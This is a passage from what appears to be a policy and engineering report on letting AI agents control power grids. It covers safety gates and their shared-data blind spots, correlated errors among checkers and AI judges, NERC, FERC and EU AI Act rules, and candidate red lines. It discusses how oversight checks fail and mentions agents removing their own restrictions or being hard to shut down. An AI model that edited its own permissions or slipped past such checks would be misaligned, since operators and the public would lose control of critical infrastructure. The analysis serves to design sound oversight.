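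TwinGridShield also omits checks that a control room would want. It does not check actions against the single-failure rule, so it would accept an action that left two parallel lines each carrying 70% of their limit, as in the earlier example. Rafy lists contingency analysis, voltage limits and sequences of actions as future work.

The release rule could also cause trouble in an emergency. Suppose a line with a limit of 500 megawatts carries 540, and the only quick remedy would bring it down to 510. Because the predicted flow is still over the limit, the gate would block the action and leave the line at 540. A better rule for emergencies might also release actions that reduce an overload without creating a new one. The experiment with wrong loads and ratings did not test this situation because it excluded cases where the grid already exceeded its limits.

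### When the gate and the agent use the same records

A gate normally uses the same state estimate, network records and device settings as the agent. If one of these is wrong, the same error may lead the agent to propose a bad action and the gate to approve it. Xia (2026) studied this in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, using a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. The agent asked to let some of them export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request was safe if the voltage everywhere stayed between 95% and 105% of normal. The agent and the gate could not see the true version of the simulated network. Both used a version built from records, into which Xia introduced ordinary mistakes.

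The ordinary gate ran a power flow and standard tests for bad measurements. Xia's alternative also used voltage readings from customers' meters, which reach the operator by a separate route. It added the predicted voltage rise to each reading and compared the sum with the limit. Suppose the state estimate puts the voltage at 103.4% and the model predicts a rise of 1.2 points. The ordinary gate calculates 104.6%, which is within the limit, and approves. If a customer's meter reads 104.1%, the new gate calculates 105.3%, which is over the limit, and refuses.

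Meter readings correct the starting voltage, but the predicted rise still comes from the records. The new gate could therefore also try a quarter or half of the request first and compare the actual rise with the prediction. If half the request is predicted to add 0.6 points and the meters show a rise of almost 1, something in the records is probably wrong. Xia also tested the simpler remedy of leaving the ordinary gate's data alone and lowering its voltage limit by half a percentage point.

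| Mistake in the records | Ordinary gate: unsafe requests approved | With a 0.5-point margin | With meter readings and a trial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but listed as on | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator one step from its recorded position | 14% | 0% | 1% |
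| Capacitor or switch in the wrong recorded position | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *Safe requests refused when the records were right* | 3% | 51% | 22% |

Recording the wrong phase was the most dangerous mistake. Local lines usually have three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar installation may connect to only one. If the records list the wrong one, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Meter readings don't fully solve this, because the same records list which phase each meter is on. Even though the readings are collected separately, they can still depend on the mistake they are supposed to reveal.

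For ordinary mistakes, checking requests with a simple margin approved at most slightly more unsafe requests than checking them with meter readings, but it refused half of the safe ones. The readings have a clearer advantage when data may be deliberately false. With corrupted data, the gate with independent evidence approved 3.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 95% for the ordinary gate.

When the recorded position of a capacitor or switch was wrong, the ordinary gate never approved an unsafe request, because its tests for bad measurements detected the conflict between the record and the measurements. But it refused 57% of safe requests in the capacitor cases and all of them in the switch cases, so it would have been of little use until somebody corrected the records.

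Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's place. They often read the meters without being told to. When the phase records were wrong, 5 of 69 unsafe requests ended above the voltage limit with no gate, 7 with the checks described in the prompt, and 1 with a gate enforcing them. These numbers are too small to rank the first two. In another test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool and did so in at least 93% of cases. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all came from actions the gate had wrongly approved. So for a careful agent, giving the gate better evidence may matter more than making its use compulsory, though a company cannot count on every future model being as careful.

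### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 1 unsafe action in 100. If they miss independently, the chance that both miss the same action is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a wrong line rating. The shared causes contribute 0.1 × 0.01, and the remaining misses still have to coincide by chance:

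0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900

Shared causes now account for more than 90% of the errors that both checks miss. A third check with the same weakness would barely help, because the joint miss rate could not fall below 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared portion to a twentieth would lower the rate for two checks to about 1 in 1,700.

Engineers call the shared portion the beta factor, and it tends to be larger than they expect. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and recommended values between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and sensors. An industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. With a beta factor of 20%, the two checks would both miss about 1 unsafe action in 480.

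Nobody seems to have measured a beta factor for an agent and its gate. It would depend on how much information the two share and could be far above a tenth. One of Xia's comparison programs relied on the state estimate and the network model. It approved the same requests as the ordinary gate, so every miss was shared and the second check added nothing.

Writing the two checks separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of one program written independently. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, possibly because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that testing cannot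 establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

A company might be tempted to use a second language model as the checker, but language models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The panel therefore carried about as much information as

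10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges

By the same formula, even a panel of thousands would be worth fewer than five independent judges. The judges were not assessing grid actions, so the figure for a control room could differ. Choosing the best models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A power-flow program at least has different weaknesses from a language model, even if both use the same records.

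### Refusals, delay and meters

A gate that catches more unsafe actions generally refuses more safe ones. Xia's 22% refusal rate for safe requests overstates what a company would see in everyday use, because every safe request in the study was within 1% of the voltage limit. With meter readings alone, the gate refused 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. Xia suggests reserving the extra check for requests with a small predicted margin. That would save effort, but the prediction comes from the records, so a wrong record could overstate a risky request's margin and let it skip the check.

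Each refusal also takes an operator's time. Suppose an agent sends 20 requests an hour, the gate wrongly refuses 22% of them, and an operator needs four minutes to review each refusal. The operator would then spend about 18 minutes of every hour reviewing safe requests. An operator who keeps finding that the gate was wrong may start overruling it out of habit.

The calculations add almost no delay, but meter readings requested on demand take minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a request to export more power from a solar farm. It is a serious problem when an operator has 15 minutes to relieve a critical corridor, and it rules out this kind of check for anything that has to act within seconds. The trial step also takes time and can itself push the voltage over the limit. In the simulations, this happened only when phase records were wrong, and in just 0.1% of those cases.

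Adding meters can make the gate refuse more safe requests, because each reading has its own error that can trigger a wrong refusal. In Xia's tests, going from one reading to sixteen raised the share of safe requests refused from 11% to 37%. More accurate meters helped more than additional ones. When the gate used readings without the trial step, cutting the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% reduced wrong refusals from 36% to 9%. A company would have to pay for those meters and for keeping their records separate from the ones the agent uses.

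All of these figures come from simulated networks in which conditions stay fixed during the gate's check. On a live network, a passing cloud may reduce solar output while the operator waits for meter readings. Xia's meter readings had random errors but were never late or missing, and all the requests near the limit came from one part of one network.

The studies also don't show how often a gate would fail in service. The 42% figure for wrong phase records applies only when a record is wrong and the request is actually unsafe, and Xia deliberately made about half of the requests unsafe. If 1% of requests involved a wrong phase record and 1% of those were unsafe, the ordinary gate would wrongly approve about 4 requests in 100,000 for this reason. Both 1% figures are invented, and a company would have to audit its own records to replace them.

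A company could learn more by running a gate alongside its control room for a year without letting it block anything. The company could then count and review the operators' orders that the gate would have refused, which would give a fair estimate of how often it refuses orders unnecessarily. The trial would give a much poorer estimate of how often the gate lets unsafe orders through, because trained operators seldom issue unsafe orders and an agent's mistakes may be of a different kind.

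## Rules that already limit AI in grid control

A company that lets an AI agent operate grid equipment must already follow rules, most of which were written before such agents existed. In North America, the binding rules are reliability standards, which cover the qualifications of control-room staff and the security of control computers. The European Union has a law on AI, but its duties for AI in electricity supply do not start until December 2027. Regulators and security agencies also publish advice that addresses AI much more directly, but it is not binding.

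### Certified people in the control room

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States when FERC approves them. About 1,673 US organisations have to comply, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). A vendor that only sells software to these organisations does not have to comply, so if an AI agent breaks a standard, the utility is responsible.

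The standard on staff credentials, PER-003, applies to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand in an area. They must staff real-time positions that affect reliability with people who hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by instructing others.

These standards require a qualified person on shift, but they don't list the decisions that person must make. Automatic generation control already sends commands every few seconds while a certified operator watches, and a company could argue that an agent is no different. PER-003 would clearly prevent the company from replacing the whole shift with software. It is much less clear how many tasks an agent could take over before the certified operator had no real role. NERC also defines a control center in terms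 of the people who do the work, as a facility hosting "operating personnel" who monitor and control the grid in real time. Georgoulis (2026) presented this definition to Texas utilities in *Aggregation of Control*.

NERC addressed AI directly in a November 2024 white paper, which recommends that the operator have the final input on actions that AI generates. The recommendation is not binding, but as a standard it would rule out giving an agent execute access without approval. "Final input" is also ambiguous. It covers an operator who has to press a button before anything happens, but it might not cover one who has 60 seconds to object.

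### Harm within 15 minutes

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards protect the computers that monitor and control the high-voltage grid. Under the definition in force (NERC, 2024), they apply to a device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm grid equipment or systems within 15 minutes of the device acting wrongly or failing to act when it should. Under the draft revision in NERC's *Technical Rationale Project 2016-02 Modifications to CIP Standards* (2022), companies may not count redundancy when they assess the harm, so a device that controls one of two parallel lines would be covered even if the other line could carry the power.

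The earlier example of an overloaded line shows how the test works. Suppose the agent swapped the two power stations and sent the order itself. At 10 megawatts a minute, the stations would have moved 150 of the 170 megawatts after 15 minutes, and the flow on the line would have risen by

150 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 45 MW

That takes it from 540 to 585 megawatts, or 117% of its limit, so the computer running this agent would be covered. CAISO's outage agents probably would not be. If one of them wrongly passed an outage at 2 a.m. for a line due to go out of service at 8 a.m., any harm would be at least six hours away. An agent that calculated a bad relay setting would probably not be covered either if nobody noticed the error until a fault months later. The test depends on how soon harm follows a mistake, although delayed harm can be just as serious.

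It is less clear whether the CIP requirements cover an AI that only gives advice. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards for years, argues that none of them apply to a language model that only advises an authorised person, because it has no impact within 15 minutes. This is plausible, since bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it, but the definition as drafted contains no exemption for advice. A company that relied on an agent to sort its control room alarms would find it difficult to argue that a missed alarm could not matter within 15 minutes. In 2011, San Diego lost power about 11 minutes after the first line tripped.

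In March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards and a set of new and revised definitions, which extend the rules to virtual machines (computers that exist only as software on shared hardware). The wording of the definition will change, but the 15-minute limit is likely to stay, because the 2022 draft kept it when adding virtual machines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the date the changes take effect, but the formula it describes, the first quarter starting at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, would give 1 July 2028.

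FERC also approved a new definition of "control center" that day, to clear up confusion between control and authority. Under it, a company that owns transmission lines has a control center if it can remotely operate equipment at two or more sites, whether or not that is its job. The same principle would be sensible for agents, because an agent that has the credentials to open a breaker can still open it when instructed not to.

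### What the CIP standards require

A company whose device meets the definition must rate the system that device belongs to as low, medium or high impact, and the rating determines which security requirements apply. Some control centers are rated by a points system. Each transmission line a center controls adds points, with more for higher voltages, and a total of 6,000 generally separates medium from low. Most systems are rated low and face fewer requirements, as FERC (2026) noted in a related order. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories. An agent at a small company could therefore directly control equipment and still be subject to only light security rules.

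Even the strict rules are about security. They cover who can reach a system, whether those people have passed a background check and had training, and what software the system runs, but not whether someone with legitimate access makes good decisions. If an agent opened a breaker because it had misread a procedure, investigators might find no breach of the CIP standards, although they could look for one if an attacker had taken over the agent and opened the same breaker.

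According to Alrich, some people who work on grid security have discussed rewriting CIP-004, the standard on personnel, so that an agent could count as a vetted employee with full electronic access. He strongly opposes this and thinks an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, partly because nobody can audit a large language model by reading it. When a model makes a mistake, its supplier can add a safeguard but can't be sure the same problem won't return in a slightly different form. A utility would also learn very little from a background check on an agent, since the next version of the model may behave differently. Alrich's weaker argument is that the grid needs complete certainty about what a device will do, which asks too much because relays don't provide it either.

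Updates are a problem for the existing rules too. CIP-010 requires companies to keep a baseline of the software on covered systems and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) warns that a vendor can update the model behind an AI tool without changing that baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect the update. The standard for remedial action schemes is stricter, because a change to a scheme's logic generally triggers a new review.

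Many agents run on a vendor's computers. The current standards handle this badly because they define assets as devices that a company can identify and list. NERC is working on a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards, which Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes as a more flexible model for cloud and third-party systems. The drafting team has kept the idea of harm within 15 minutes but applied it to services instead of devices. In *Back to the "Definitions Wars"?*, Alrich approves of that choice but doubts that NERC or FERC will accept the new standards unless the team defines "cyber service".

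### NERC and FERC since the white paper

Neither body appears to have turned the white paper's advice on final input into a standard. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the emerging risks that NERC set out to compare with its CIP standards. The roadmap's main recommendations address more familiar weaknesses with stronger log-in checks for remote access, protection for control data sent over public telecoms networks, and better basic security, such as keeping an inventory of equipment. NERC also wants to give the cloud project a higher priority. None of the roadmap's summary recommendations proposes a standard specifically for AI.

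FERC and NERC have moved faster on AI's demand for electricity. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules deal with AI companies as customers whose demand could destabilise the grid. They do not cover whether an AI agent may redispatch a utility's generators.

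### Advice from the cyber agencies

Nine security agencies in seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, wrote the most specific advice, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It is for owners and operators of all kinds of critical infrastructure and concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents. Every action in it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

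The agencies think AI can hallucinate and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They use "safety" to mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people and property. This clearly applies to an agent deciding when to cut the fuel to a boiler, but less clearly to one deciding which town to disconnect to save the rest of the grid, because the harm from a blackout is mostly indirect.

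More generally, the agencies also recommend that companies limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of the safety risk and because AI may respond too slowly. They accept some automatic control rather than recommending a ban, and note that certain local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or holding a known safe state. They say language models typically belong in business networks, possibly working on data exported from the control system. Where AI does change control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to bring a person in.

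The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the fallback. For redispatch, the fallback would be the existing dispatch program and an operator with a phone. The agencies share Bainbridge's worry that operators may lose the skills to take over.

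The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent way back in, so that attackers can't use it as a route to the equipment. This advice is less prominent, but it might restrict agents more than anything above. An agent with read-only access can work within such a design, and so can one with draft access if an operator enters its orders by hand. Execute access needs a path for commands into the control network, so a company that granted it would have to depart from the design or build a tightly controlled exception.

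The agencies recommend logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. That would help an investigator work out whether the operator or the agent had opened a breaker. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is still unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial control.

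### The EU's AI Act

Unlike the NERC standards, the AI Act directly binds the vendor, or "provider", that develops a system, as well as the deployer that uses it. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk if the provider intends it as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

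The main question for a grid operator is therefore what counts as a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined one as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The second half of that definition could cover much grid software. Amendments in 2026 changed the definition, and on 19 May the European Commission published its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to use it as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 June, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

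The draft takes a narrow view. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The provider intends the system as a safety component.
- The system's intended use is in managing and operating the infrastructure, in this case the supply of electricity.
- The organisation using it is a "critical entity", which a national government has designated under a separate EU directive.

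To be a safety component, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. It may do so by detecting a dangerous situation or an urgent need for maintenance, by preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or by supervising another system that does one of these things. An agent that armed a remedial action scheme or changed relay settings would be supervising a system that opens breakers, even if the agent never opened one itself.

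The draft excludes systems that only inform people or optimise cost and performance from the high-risk category. Its electricity examples of excluded systems include cybersecurity monitoring, and demand forecasting if separate systems handle the core safety functions. Its high-risk examples include AI that guards the perimeter of electricity sites and AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown procedures. Since the anomaly-detection system only monitors, a read-only agent can be high-risk in Europe, while Alrich would exempt an advisory agent in North America.

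None of the electricity examples in McCann FitzGerald's summary is a system that controls power flows, but two of the road traffic examples are closer to grid control. AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, because the Commission considers that it directly protects physical integrity. A system that analyses traffic flow and offers insights, without directly triggering changes, is not high-risk. These road examples suggest, by analogy, that execute access would make a grid agent more likely to count as high-risk.

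Under the third condition, the same agent is high-risk at a company designated as a critical entity and unregulated by this part of the Act at any other company. A customer does not have to tell its AI supplier that it is a critical entity, and can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents. The supplier might therefore not know that the law treats this use of its product as high-risk, unless those documents make it clear.

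### Delay and human oversight

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The separate rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. A system used by a public authority has to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some of Europe's grid operators are state-owned, so this deadline could apply to them, depending on how "public authority" is defined. The exemption gives companies a reason to install agents early. Replacing the language model inside an agent should count as a significant design change, but a vendor that updates its models every few months would have a strong interest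 in arguing that it doesn't.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It requires human confirmation of results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For a grid agent, supervision with a working stop control could be enough, and limits set in advance might be too, if they suited the risk. That makes Article 14 more compatible with fast automation than NERC's white paper is. Its weak point on a grid is the assumption that an agent can be stopped in a safe state. For example,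 stopping an agent when it has disconnected only half the customers it needed to disconnect would not leave it in a safe state.

### Two agents under these rules

Suppose a transmission operator gives two agents built on language models permission to execute commands. The first redispatches generation to relieve overloaded lines. The second disconnects customers in an emergency and decides for itself how many and where. In Europe, the operator is a designated critical entity.

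| Rule | Force | Agent that redispatches | Agent that sheds load |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC operator certification | Binding | Certified person must be on shift | Same |
| NERC CIP standards | Binding | Apply, since an error can overload a line within 15 minutes | Apply, since an error acts at once |
| NERC standard on remedial action schemes | Binding | Probably does not apply | Applies if the agent responds automatically to predetermined conditions |
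| NERC white paper | Advice | Operator has final input | Same, which is impractical if seconds count |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Advice | Limit control without a human in the loop | Same, and possibly no language model at all |
| EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Depends on the intended purpose | Probably high-risk |

The redispatch agent's status in Europe depends on how the vendor describes its purpose. If the stated purpose is to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's limits, the agent looks like optimisation and is excluded. The same software could look like a safety component if its stated purpose is to prevent overheated lines from sagging into trees. A vendor would prefer the first description, and could add that relays still protect the lines, much as separate systems handle safety in the draft's forecasting example. By that argument, almost no redispatch agent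 would be high-risk, because almost every line has a relay.

Load shedding fits the draft guidelines better because its purpose is to limit the damage from a disturbance. A lawyer could object that it protects continuity of supply, while the draft is about physical harm. This objection seems weak because the draft's examples include monitoring of grid stability, but adding an example of automatic disconnection to the final guidelines could settle it.

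In North America, the strictest check on the second agent would come from the standard on remedial action schemes, which requires an outside review before a scheme goes into service and an analysis each time it operates. But NERC defines such a scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions and then acts automatically. An agent that judged each emergency afresh might fall outside this definition and get a lighter review, even though it would be less predictable. The definition also excludes automatic sequences that only an operator can start. If an operator had to press a button before the agent began disconnecting customers, the company could argue that the standard no longer applied, even if the operator had no time to check the agent's plan. The company could not rely on the agent alone, however, because NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, requires transmission operators to plan for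 manual load shedding under an operator's control.

The rules apply much less to firms that manage batteries, car chargers or data-centre demand for thousands of customers, because such firms may be neither designated critical entities in Europe nor registered with NERC. The CIP roadmap recommends continued monitoring of large loads, car-charging equipment and firms that pool small energy resources, because their effect on the grid is growing. Until the rules cover those firms, an agent that changes 1,000 megawatts of demand at customers' premises could face fewer legal limits than one that switches a single transmission line.

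## Where a line could coherently sit

The binding rules on AI in grid control set duties for companies but do not list any grid action that an AI agent may never take. Campaigners and scientists have proposed absolute limits for AI in general, and some of these, as worded, would apply to the power grid.

### Who has proposed red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a ban on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, and it urges governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, but one of its examples is a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". That covers an attacker's agent but not one that a system operator installs. Another example is a ban on AI systems that people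 cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over them. A grid agent might fall under this ban if the control room could not run the grid without it.

The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months. The same six subjects came up every time (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety), and running a power grid was not among them.

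A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, comes closer to a rule for grids by listing "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" among unacceptable uses. The post argues that a red line must be precise enough to test, with clear cases on both sides and a grey area that case studies gradually narrow. Its phrase about infrastructure is not yet that precise, because it leaves open whether settings that engineers chose in advance count as oversight.

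According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the UN Secretary-General has made the broader demand that in every high-stakes decision "machines can inform, but humans must decide – and answer". His examples were justice, healthcare and policing, but grid operators also make high-stakes decisions.

Some of this work predates the Global Call. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of leading scientists, proposed that governments register powerful models and make access to global markets depend on domestic rules. More recently, participants in closed-door sessions described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) looked for diplomatic routes to measurable, enforceable thresholds.

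### The case for more autonomy

Others think more autonomous control would make grids safer. Williams and Mezossy-Dona, in *Why we can't just wait for AI to solve the energy transition*, argue that power flows now change so fast that a resilient grid must sense, decide and act almost instantly. They expect AI to help greatly with dispatch, congestion and flexible demand, but they see the shortage of sensors and fast controls inside the grid as the bottleneck and want to fix that first. They run a company that makes grid hardware, so they stand to gain from that priority. It also fits what happened in Spain, where the idle shunt reactors needed an automatic switch rather than a language model.

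The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes a security argument for autonomy in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. After four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, it concluded that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up, and it wants AI-enabled defences in operational technology. A strict approval rule would delay an agent trying to cut off a compromised substation computer. Cutting it off within seconds might save equipment, but might also leave the control room unable to see that substation.

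Any limit on an AI agent makes the outcome worse when the agent would have done better than whoever acts in its place. Human operators can be slow to notice problems. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to recognise that their alarms had failed.

### Six candidate lines

The proposals above are too general to test against grid actions, so the six below are more precise. The numbers in them are only examples.

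1. Review time: no AI system may act on the grid before a qualified person has had time to review the action.
2. Approval: no AI system may act on the grid until a qualified person has approved that action.
3. SIL ceiling: no AI system may form part of a safety function above SIL 1.
4. Action cap: without a person's approval, no AI system may change generation or demand by more than 200 megawatts in any 30 minutes, or do anything that people could not reverse within 30 minutes.
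5. Protected settings: no AI system may have authority to change protection settings, operating limits, load-shedding priorities or its own permissions.
6. Removability: no company may depend on an AI system that it could not switch off at any time and still run the grid.

A workable line should leave existing relays lawful and stop the harmful cases. An inspector should be able to check compliance from configuration files and logs. Obeying the line must not make an emergency worse, even when there are only seconds to act.

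The harmful cases include an agent that swaps two power stations in a redispatch order, a wrong relay setting that nobody notices until the next fault, an agent that removes its own restrictions, and many fleets of small devices that act at the same time.

The table assumes that an AI system takes each action without a person's approval. That includes the actions of the relay and the reactor switch, although today these normally use fixed logic. Including them shows whether a line depends on a definition of "AI" to keep ordinary equipment lawful.

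| Action | Review time | Approval | SIL ceiling | Action cap | Protected settings | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-shedding relay disconnects customers | Forbidden | Forbidden | No SIL to apply | One relay allowed, a large scheme forbidden | Allowed | Needs a conventional relay as back-up |
| Shunt reactor switches automatically | Forbidden if it acts in seconds | Forbidden | No SIL to apply | Allowed | Allowed | Operators must be able to switch it |
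| Agent redispatches 170 MW | Allowed after a delay | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Dispatch program and staff must remain |
| Agent orders a line out of service | Allowed after a delay | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the line can return in 30 minutes | Allowed | Staff must be able to plan switching |
| Agent changes relay settings | Allowed after a delay | Forbidden | No SIL to apply | Allowed | Forbidden | Protection engineers must remain |
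| Agent restores the grid after a blackout | Allowed after a delay | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed in small steps | Allowed, but a person must inhibit any relays | Crews must be able to restore it alone |

The approval line has the same result in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a load-shedding relay from an agent that rewrites relay settings. Only the protected-settings line clearly allows the relay and forbids the agent from rewriting its settings.

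### Review time and approval

The review-time line would ban any relay that counted as AI, which is a practical problem because one commercial relay already contains a small neural network. Regulators could exempt that relay by limiting the line to AI agents. But a vendor could then sell a trained controller that acts just as fast, and it would be exempt too because it does not choose its own steps.

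A required wait of a few minutes would still let through mistakes that cause harm only later. An agent could propose a wrong relay setting, wait the required time and apply it, and the harm might come months later. An inspector could use the time stamps to confirm that someone had time to review the setting, but not whether anyone reviewed it.

Opponents would point out that this line bans AI from the jobs where people can help least. Defenders can answer that fixed-logic devices already do those jobs and that engineers can work out how they will behave. That answer is good for load shedding but weaker for fast voltage control, where the right response may depend on the state of the whole grid. The line probably does little harm today, but it would do more if trained controllers proved better than fixed ones, so it is poorly suited to a permanent ban.

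Requiring human approval of every action would be unworkable because there are too many actions. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the software that restores frequency in Europe as sending new instructions every 4 to 10 seconds. Approving each round of instructions would take 360 to 900 approvals an hour. If that software counted as AI, the requirement would in effect ban it.

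Supporters could reply that a person should approve the plan and not each signal. An operator would approve the move of 170 megawatts once, and software would then send the individual targets. This is sensible, but someone has to decide how much a single plan may cover. If a company asked its operator to approve a whole day's actions at 6 a.m., its records would show human approval for all of them, but the company would be controlling the agent through settings.

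The logs would prove only that somebody pressed a button, not that the person had the time, independent information and workable alternative that a real approval needs. If an order has the two stations swapped, the line prevents the error only if the operator notices the swap. In an emergency the line does harm, because the agent waits for approval while conditions on the grid get worse.

Human approval works well for planned switching and most restoration steps, which are slow and few. A rule requiring approval for those actions would be much easier to defend than a rule requiring it for everything.

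### A ceiling based on SIL

A SIL ceiling works even when there are only seconds to act, because it limits in advance which functions a company may give to AI and needs no decision during the event. Where a function has a SIL, an inspector can easily check compliance by comparing the list of graded functions with the list of systems that contain AI. In a power station, the ceiling would keep a neural network out of a SIL 2 boiler trip.

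The line would apply to very little on the network itself, because few functions there have a safety integrity level (SIL) and redispatch is not a safety function. An agent could therefore overload a power line by sending the wrong redispatch order without coming near the ceiling. It could also cause a function with a SIL to be needed more often, like the boiler agent that caused low water five times as often.

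Regulators could answer this by grading grid functions, but small differences in the estimates would then decide where AI was allowed. With a ceiling at SIL 1, a relay scheme that needed a failure probability no higher than 0.011 could contain AI, while one that needed 0.009 could not. That is an odd basis for an absolute ban, though it may be acceptable in an engineering standard, where people can dispute the estimate and revise it.

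### A cap on size and irreversibility

The action cap limits the damage from a mistake even if no one predicted it. A company can build the cap into the software that sends commands, and an inspector can check compliance by adding up the megawatts in the logs.

The cap has to cover any 30-minute period. If it applied to fixed half-hours, an agent could move 200 megawatts at 11:59 and another 200 at 12:01. Suppose the agent mixes up the two stations and moves 170 megawatts the wrong way. If the cap counts every megawatt moved, reversing the mistake would bring the total to 340, so the agent would need approval. If it counts only the net change, the agent could reverse the mistake without approval, but it could also move 170 megawatts back and forth repeatedly.

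The cap's main weakness is that megawatts measure the size of an action, not its consequences. Switching off a line doesn't directly change generation or demand, but one such disconnection started the European blackout of 2006. Changing a relay setting doesn't either, and an engineer can reverse it in minutes if anyone notices the error.

The limit on irreversible actions helps only partly, because people can't always tell in advance which actions will be reversible. Arizona Public Service misjudged this in 2011, when it expected to reconnect its failed line within minutes. Also, reconnecting a town after an hour does not undo the harm to someone whose medical equipment lost power.

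Defenders of the cap could apply it to predicted consequences instead, such as the demand at risk if one more line failed. A gate could calculate this before releasing the action. That would catch many dangerous switching orders. But compliance would depend on the gate's model and records, so an inspector could no longer confirm it from the logs alone.

A cap can be too low in an emergency. Operators would have had to disconnect 1,500 megawatts to avert the 2003 blackout, more than seven times the limit used here. A conventional load-shedding scheme or an operator would have to disconnect the rest, so the cap works in such a case only if that safeguard exists and is fast enough.

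### Fifteen fleets under one model

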